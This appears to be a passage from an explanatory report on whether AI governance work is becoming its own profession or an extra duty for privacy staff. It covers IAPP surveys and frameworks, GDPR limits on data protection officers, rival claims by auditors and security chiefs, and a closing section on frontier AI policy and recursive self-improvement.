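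A better survey would ask people who do AI governance what work they did before, and would not recruit them through any one profession's association. Without such a survey, the most reasonable reading is that most privacy professionals now do some AI governance, but somebody else leads it in most organizations. This fits what Hughes wrote in October 2023, when he expected existing professionals to fill only part of the gap.

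### A new profession or one more duty?

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Hughes asked his audience who was responsible for AI, or for its governance, ethics or safety, inside their organization. Almost everyone raised a hand. He then asked them to keep it up if they were also responsible for something else, and saw "almost a complete overlap", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Hughes thought this showed how complex organizations had become. It also suggests that nearly everyone in the room did AI governance in addition to another job.

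A show of hands at an IAPP panel is weak evidence about anyone else, but the 2024 survey results are consistent with it. Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organization would need no additional AI governance staff over the next year, but only 8% said it was recruiting AI governance professionals. Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that organizations may be moving people over from other departments. The recruitment rate was no higher where privacy led. It was 36% where product development led, but judging from the percentages, that group had only about 14 organizations.

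AI governance could still become a profession. Privacy did, even though many companies made an existing employee the data protection officer when the GDPR arrived, and the law allows these officers to have other duties. The outcome probably depends on whether AI governance comes to require enough distinct knowledge, and enough of people's time, that employers stop treating it as an extra duty.

SFIA, a skills framework that employers use to describe digital jobs, offers a reason for doubt. Its guidance treats governance, risk management, quality assurance, compliance and ethics as established skills that people can apply to AI, so AI governance does not need a separate set. People at responsibility level 4 contribute to governance, those at level 5 define and lead it, and those at levels 6 and 7 set strategy for the organization. SFIA has an obvious interest in getting employers to use its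 existing categories, but its approach suits the hiring example fairly well. A privacy manager would have to learn what the bias test requires, while a good statistician already knows most of it.

There are some signs of dedicated AI governance jobs. Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports one governance position for every seven roles building AI. Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits if companies worry about this gap. The ratio also doesn't show whether the people in those governance jobs used to work in privacy or have other duties.

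### Eight kinds of work

The IAPP's AI Governance Skills Framework, published on 30 September 2026, approaches the question by examining what AI governance work involves. Between January and July, Casovan and her colleagues collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries. They combined these with the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and research by outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They then sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

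Privacy isn't one of the framework's eight categories, but privacy professionals can still fit into it because the categories describe kinds of work rather than the fields people come from. Legal, policy and governance work are probably closest to what they already do, as at BT. Risk and assurance partly overlap with privacy. A privacy professional can check whether a vendor has documented its tests, but may not be able to tell whether the tests were any good. Ethics is harder to place, since privacy teams have long considered fairness but rarely had the final say on it. Most technical and product work, such as building monitoring into a model or deciding whether a product is ready to launch, falls outside privacy.

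The framework's executive functions cover the leaders who oversee AI governance and are accountable for it, and its professional profiles cover the people who support the work. The IAPP borrowed the template for describing each role from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had described security jobs in a similar way.

Casovan writes that AI governance "is not just one thing" and compares it to a team sport whose rules are still changing. Product, legal, engineering and policy staff all take part, and their responsibilities overlap so much that they can duplicate one another's work. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that privacy staff are becoming *the* AI governance staff. Casovan's own career doesn't fit that idea either, since before joining the IAPP she ran the Responsible AI Institute and was director of data architecture and innovation for the Canadian government, according to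 IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional*.

But job profiles probably understate how much AI governance work privacy professionals do, while surveys of IAPP members probably overstate it. A company that asks its privacy manager to review a hiring tool doesn't usually advertise a new position, so job ads would miss that manager. Casovan's team used both sources, which should make the framework a better guide to the range of work than one based on either alone.

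## What are the objections to modelling AI governance on privacy?

Omer Tene, who was the IAPP's chief knowledge officer before he became a partner at the law firm Goodwin Procter, questioned the privacy profession's move into AI. TeachPrivacy's *Is AI Policy a Privacy Issue?*, a notice for an online debate, quotes an essay in which he wrote that most of the policy issues AI raises "have little to do with privacy" and warned that people whose only tool is a hammer treat everything as a nail.

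Goldman reports in *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone's Detriment* that Tene also asked whether an "overwhelmingly privacy board" should oversee an AI governance program. Tene was talking about the IAPP's AI Governance Center, and the "board" may have been either its advisory board or the directors who approved the center.

Kris Klein, who runs the IAPP in Canada, answered Tene in a column for the IAPP (2025). According to Klein, Tene had suggested that the two fields perhaps shouldn't mingle as much as people like Hughes wanted. That is broader than the words Goldman and TeachPrivacy quote, which advise privacy policymakers to learn more before they act. Klein, a friend of Tene's, suspected he was at least partly playing devil's advocate. Tene is now a senior fellow at the IAPP and has spoken at its conferences about the EU AI Act and AI vendors (IAPP,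 *Omer Tene*). He evidently doesn't want privacy people to stay out of AI altogether.

Klein replied that by 2025 the fields had undoubtedly become intertwined with each other and with cybersecurity. Some evidence from outside the IAPP supports this. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 1,143 American privacy job postings in the summer of 2025 and found that more than half mentioned AI. They concluded that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy jobs, though they also found dedicated AI governance roles. The count is probably a little high, because a program searched for terms like "machine learning" and could have included postings that used them only to describe the employer's products.

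Tene asked whether privacy people should take the lead on AI. Klein answered that they already work on it, which doesn't show that they should lead. Fields can overlap for bad reasons, such as a chief executive assigning AI to a team just because it already has a relevant form. The IAPP also spent two years encouraging the overlap between privacy and AI governance.

Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, gave a better reply in an article for the IAPP. Tanriverdi argued that most AI governance work consists of asking why a model exists, what data goes into it, whom it affects and who is accountable when it fails, rather than working on algorithms. Somebody has to check the fairness measures and notice when a model's performance drifts, but that person needn't have a privacy background. This is a good defence of letting a privacy manager run a review.

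It is a weaker defence of letting privacy managers decide what matters most. Goldman, a law professor, worries that privacy experts will give privacy too much weight over other concerns. He published his post the day before the IAPP launched its center, and he was criticizing privacy law, not the profession. But his worry applies to the hiring tool in the last section, where a habit of collecting less data could interfere with the bias test.

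Solove (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, quotes Goldman and disagrees with him. He argues that AI's privacy problems are often variations on old ones, and that well-designed privacy law could go a long way toward solving them. His list of privacy problems includes biased decisions and AI-generated deception. Goldman objects to roughly this kind of breadth, because he thinks the definition of privacy has no natural boundary. Solove may be right about the law, but classifying discrimination as a privacy problem doesn't teach privacy managers statistics.

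The merger could also be bad for privacy. Troester-Falk warns that a privacy team that absorbs everyone else's AI work can "dilute the privacy function over time". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Evolving Notions of Privacy and Data Governance Briefing Sheet* (2025) describes data protection leaders working out how to oversee AI without neglecting their original job. These leaders have a financial reason to accept the extra work. Dinstein and Brown's *Is the 'privacy pro' role dead?* cites a salary guide from Brown's firm in which privacy jobs with a broader remit pay 25–30% more than traditional ones.

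### Can a data protection officer also run AI governance?

Some privacy professionals face a legal obstacle to taking on AI governance. Article 38(6) of the GDPR bars a data protection officer from other work that creates a conflict of interests, and an officer who decides how the company uses AI could end up monitoring their own decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this rule in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), a case that did not involve AI. FC worked for the German company X-FAB and chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the group's other German companies each also made him their DPO. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection officer. FC sued to keep the position and won in the lower courts. X-FAB appealed, arguing that the two posts were incompatible, and Germany's Federal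 Labour Court asked the CJEU what counts as a conflict.

The CJEU answered that a DPO can hold another post, but not one that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices independently. National courts must assess each case by looking at the company's organization and policies, so the CJEU left FC's case to the German court. The CJEU also said that a country may give DPOs more job security than the GDPR does, but not so much that a company can't remove one who has a conflict of interest.

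Suppose the company with the hiring tool has a DPO. The DPO could safely advise on the purchase, object that the vendor keeps CVs for too long and recommend against buying. Deciding to train the tool on ten years of applications would almost certainly fail the test. Voting on the committee that approves AI projects is a harder case. Approving a project isn't quite the same as designing it, but a DPO who voted for the tool may be slow to find fault with it a year later.

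*Two hats, many clashes?*, a note on the ruling by the Irish law firm Matheson, gives a DPO who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer as a common example of a conflict of interest. A head of AI with similar powers would probably have the same conflict, so DPOs who accept such a job could lose the DPO post and its legal protection.

The law firm CMS thinks privacy professionals can be valuable in AI governance, but lists overwork, lack of technical knowledge and conflicts of interest as the risks. Its example of a conflict, which differs from the one in the *X-FAB* case, is a person responsible for both data protection and an AI system. Data protection principles call for collecting less data, but that person may want more data to make the system trustworthy.

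CMS recommends training, regular meetings between departments, clear roles and reporting lines, and the use of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Clear roles matter most here, because a course in machine learning doesn't make a DPO more independent. The obvious arrangement is for the DPO to advise while somebody else decides, which mostly removes the conflict but means that the DPO isn't leading AI governance. A small company may also struggle to find a second person to make the decisions.

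This rule applies only to DPOs. It doesn't stop other privacy managers, including nearly all chief privacy officers at purely American companies, from taking charge of AI. It may still be unwise for the same person to approve a system and then audit it.

### Auditors and security chiefs

Other professions want some of this work too. Shepherd (2026), in *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'*, interviewed Erik Prusch, who runs the audit and security association ISACA. "SOX" is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American financial reporting law passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Prusch was a chief financial officer when it took effect, and remembered that companies took years to work out what they had to do. He expects them to do the same amount of work on AI five or even ten times faster, without settled rules.

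The comparison suits ISACA because Sarbanes-Oxley created a lot of work for auditors, much as the GDPR did for privacy staff. ISACA is preparing its own AI credential, but it doesn't seem to want sole charge of AI governance. Yener and colleagues report that a 2025 ISACA article described privacy, cybersecurity and legal departments managing AI risk together, with privacy as a distinct pillar.

Security chiefs have a strong practical argument, and Gu sets it out well in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*. Gu is chief information security officer (CISO) for China at the consumer health company Haleon. A privacy team can forbid employees to paste sensitive data into unapproved AI tools, but the company needs security staff to detect whether they do it anyway. If the company gives everyone an AI assistant that searches internal documents, somebody has to stop it from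 showing people files they couldn't otherwise open. The assistant's logs may also contain health records and trade secrets, so somebody has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

Gu nevertheless calls it "the wrong conclusion" that the CISO should take over privacy, and says effective AI governance needs legal, privacy, security, data and business teams. Gu holds the IAPP's AI governance certification and wrote this for the IAPP's website, where a security chief who wanted privacy professionals kept out of AI would probably not publish.

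Casovan accepts that AI governance work is spreading beyond privacy staff. She told AdExchanger, in *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, that companies were bringing in cybersecurity, data governance and assurance staff, which raised the question of how to train accountants and internal auditors to review AI. In some companies, she said, a privacy employee now worked almost full-time on AI governance, and someone else had taken over privacy.

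The same article reports recent IAPP research in which 67% said that the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance. The figure in the IAPP's spring 2024 survey was 22%. Casovan said that the association was talking to privacy professionals, which "introduces a little bias", though the bias could easily be large. If the two figures were comparable, privacy teams would have taken over most of the field in about two years, and the strong claim about privacy staff would be much more plausible. Part of the rise is probably real, but the figure can't show how much.

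The competition between associations is also relevant to whether AI governance needs its own profession. If auditors take an audit body's AI certificate and privacy managers take the IAPP's, AI governance could end up as a specialism within several professions. Companies would still have trained people, which is most of what Hughes wants, but they wouldn't share the norms that he thinks a profession provides.

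### The IAPP sells what it recommends

Another objection is that the IAPP stands to benefit financially from the profession Hughes promotes. He says the world needs trained and certified AI governance professionals, and the IAPP sells training and certification and runs the conferences. Neither Tene nor Goldman makes this objection in the passages above, but it is an obvious one. The May 2023 open letter calling on members to act also announced a center to help them do so. IAPP's *AI Governance Center* page still offers training and certification alongside free advice on how to build trustworthy AI governance.

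The IAPP is a not-for-profit, so no shareholders profit from its sales, but it still has reasons to sell an AI certification. It has several hundred salaries to pay, and a successful certification brings it members, income and influence.

The IAPP's neutrality on what an AI law should say may be sincere, but the organization still has a stake in whether one passes, since almost any such law would lead companies to look for trained staff.

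To its credit, the IAPP publishes people who complicate its case. Klein described Tene's doubts in a column for members. Troester-Falk wrote on the IAPP's site that privacy professionals who feel out of their depth tend to seek "another credential" before they notice how much they already know. The association also published its 2024 survey results, which count against the strong claim.

Any bias shows up more in Hughes's speeches and forecasts than in the published surveys. It makes sense to be equally cautious about his forecasts and those of ISACA's chief executive, who also predicts an enormous amount of work for people like ISACA's members. The IAPP's best answer would be evidence that its certificate holders catch problems that others miss.

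### Does compliance protect people or companies?

Privacy could also be the wrong model because it hasn't worked very well. Ari Waldman, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies often respond to privacy laws with symbols of compliance, such as policies, assessments and audit trails, instead of real protection. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, watched demonstrations of their products and read the industry's literature. If he is right, copying the privacy profession could give AI governance a lot of paperwork that protects companies from regulators but does little for anyone else.

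Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a much more favourable view in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. These officers tried to work out what customers would expect a company to do with their data, rather than treating privacy as a formality. In Yener and colleagues' summary, the research showed that privacy officers became important inside companies and helped turn formal legal requirements into internal practice.

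One of the two studies asked admired privacy chiefs about their own work, which helps show what a strong program looks like but little about how common such programs are. Waldman interviewed engineers, who can see whether the privacy team's rules change the product, but his sample wasn't random either. Neither study measured whether customers were better off. Both findings could be right if a few leading companies took privacy seriously while many others just bought the software and filed the forms. The GDPR also took effect between the two studies, and a longer list of legal duties may have encouraged more form-filling.

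This could also happen with AI. A company could complete an impact assessment for its hiring tool, record that the vendor "tests for bias" and have a certified professional sign the form, all without looking at any test results. Gu makes a similar point about security, arguing that a privacy principle means little until a company builds it into working controls.

The advice privacy leaders now give each other might make things worse. Dinstein and Brown say that privacy professionals should show their boards that a program returns more than it costs, and should say "here's how" instead of "no". They consider this progress, and it may well get privacy staff into more meetings. But people promoted for enabling the use of data have a reason to approve the next use. Goldman fears the opposite, that privacy professionals will become gatekeepers who can always find a reason to object to a new product.

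Paperwork has some value even when the company's motives are poor, because a regulator or a court can compare a written assessment with what the company did. Without the assessment, a rejected job applicant would have less evidence. So Waldman's research is a stronger argument against a bad AI governance profession than against having one at all. It also suggests that exams are the easy part of building the profession, since they can test whether somebody knows what a bias test is but not whether they would delay a launch until somebody ran one.

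### Frontier AI

The IAPP's argument is mostly about organizations that buy AI or build it into their own products and operations. It applies much less to the few companies that develop the most advanced models, or to the fear that those models could cause a catastrophe.

According to InformationWeek, Hughes was reluctant in May 2023 to call AI an existential threat, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He was more worried that fake content would destroy people's trust in the news before the next American presidential election, and that models would reproduce the racism and misogyny in their training data. Somebody inside an ordinary company could do something about these problems.

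By the end of 2026, Hughes's colleagues were writing about catastrophic risk directly. On 2 December, Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that it was still the main topic in the United States, particularly on the coasts, while other regions tended to worry more about systems already in use. Some people at her panel at an IAPP conference in Brussels were concerned that fear of a catastrophe could overshadow present problems. Casovan thought both kinds of risk deserved attention. She argued that the decisions weren't only up to developers in frontier labs, because the people who buy, use and govern AI also shape how it develops. She found that both camps wanted people to direct AI's growth, stay in the loop and carry out independent audits.

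Two days later, Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, described how quickly the policy debate had moved. Earlier laws treated an AI model as a finished product that a company could test before release. Newer proposals deal with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems until the process sustains itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed putting independent evaluators inside the labs and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. A bill in the US House of Representatives would require quarterly reports on how far companies had automated their research. Zweifel-Keegan noted that recursive self-improvement was still loosely defined.

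The article also quotes METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, which warned that public evidence couldn't rule out AI research speeding up so drastically within a couple of years that people could no longer understand catastrophic risks and react to them. This poses a problem for Casovan's emphasis on keeping people in the loop, which helps only if they have time to understand what they see. An AI governance manager at a bank can refuse to buy a model, restrict what it can access or switch it off, but can't slow down the lab training the next one.

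Some of the new proposals would create governance jobs at the labs for evaluators and auditors. They would need to know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a career in privacy is not much preparation for that.
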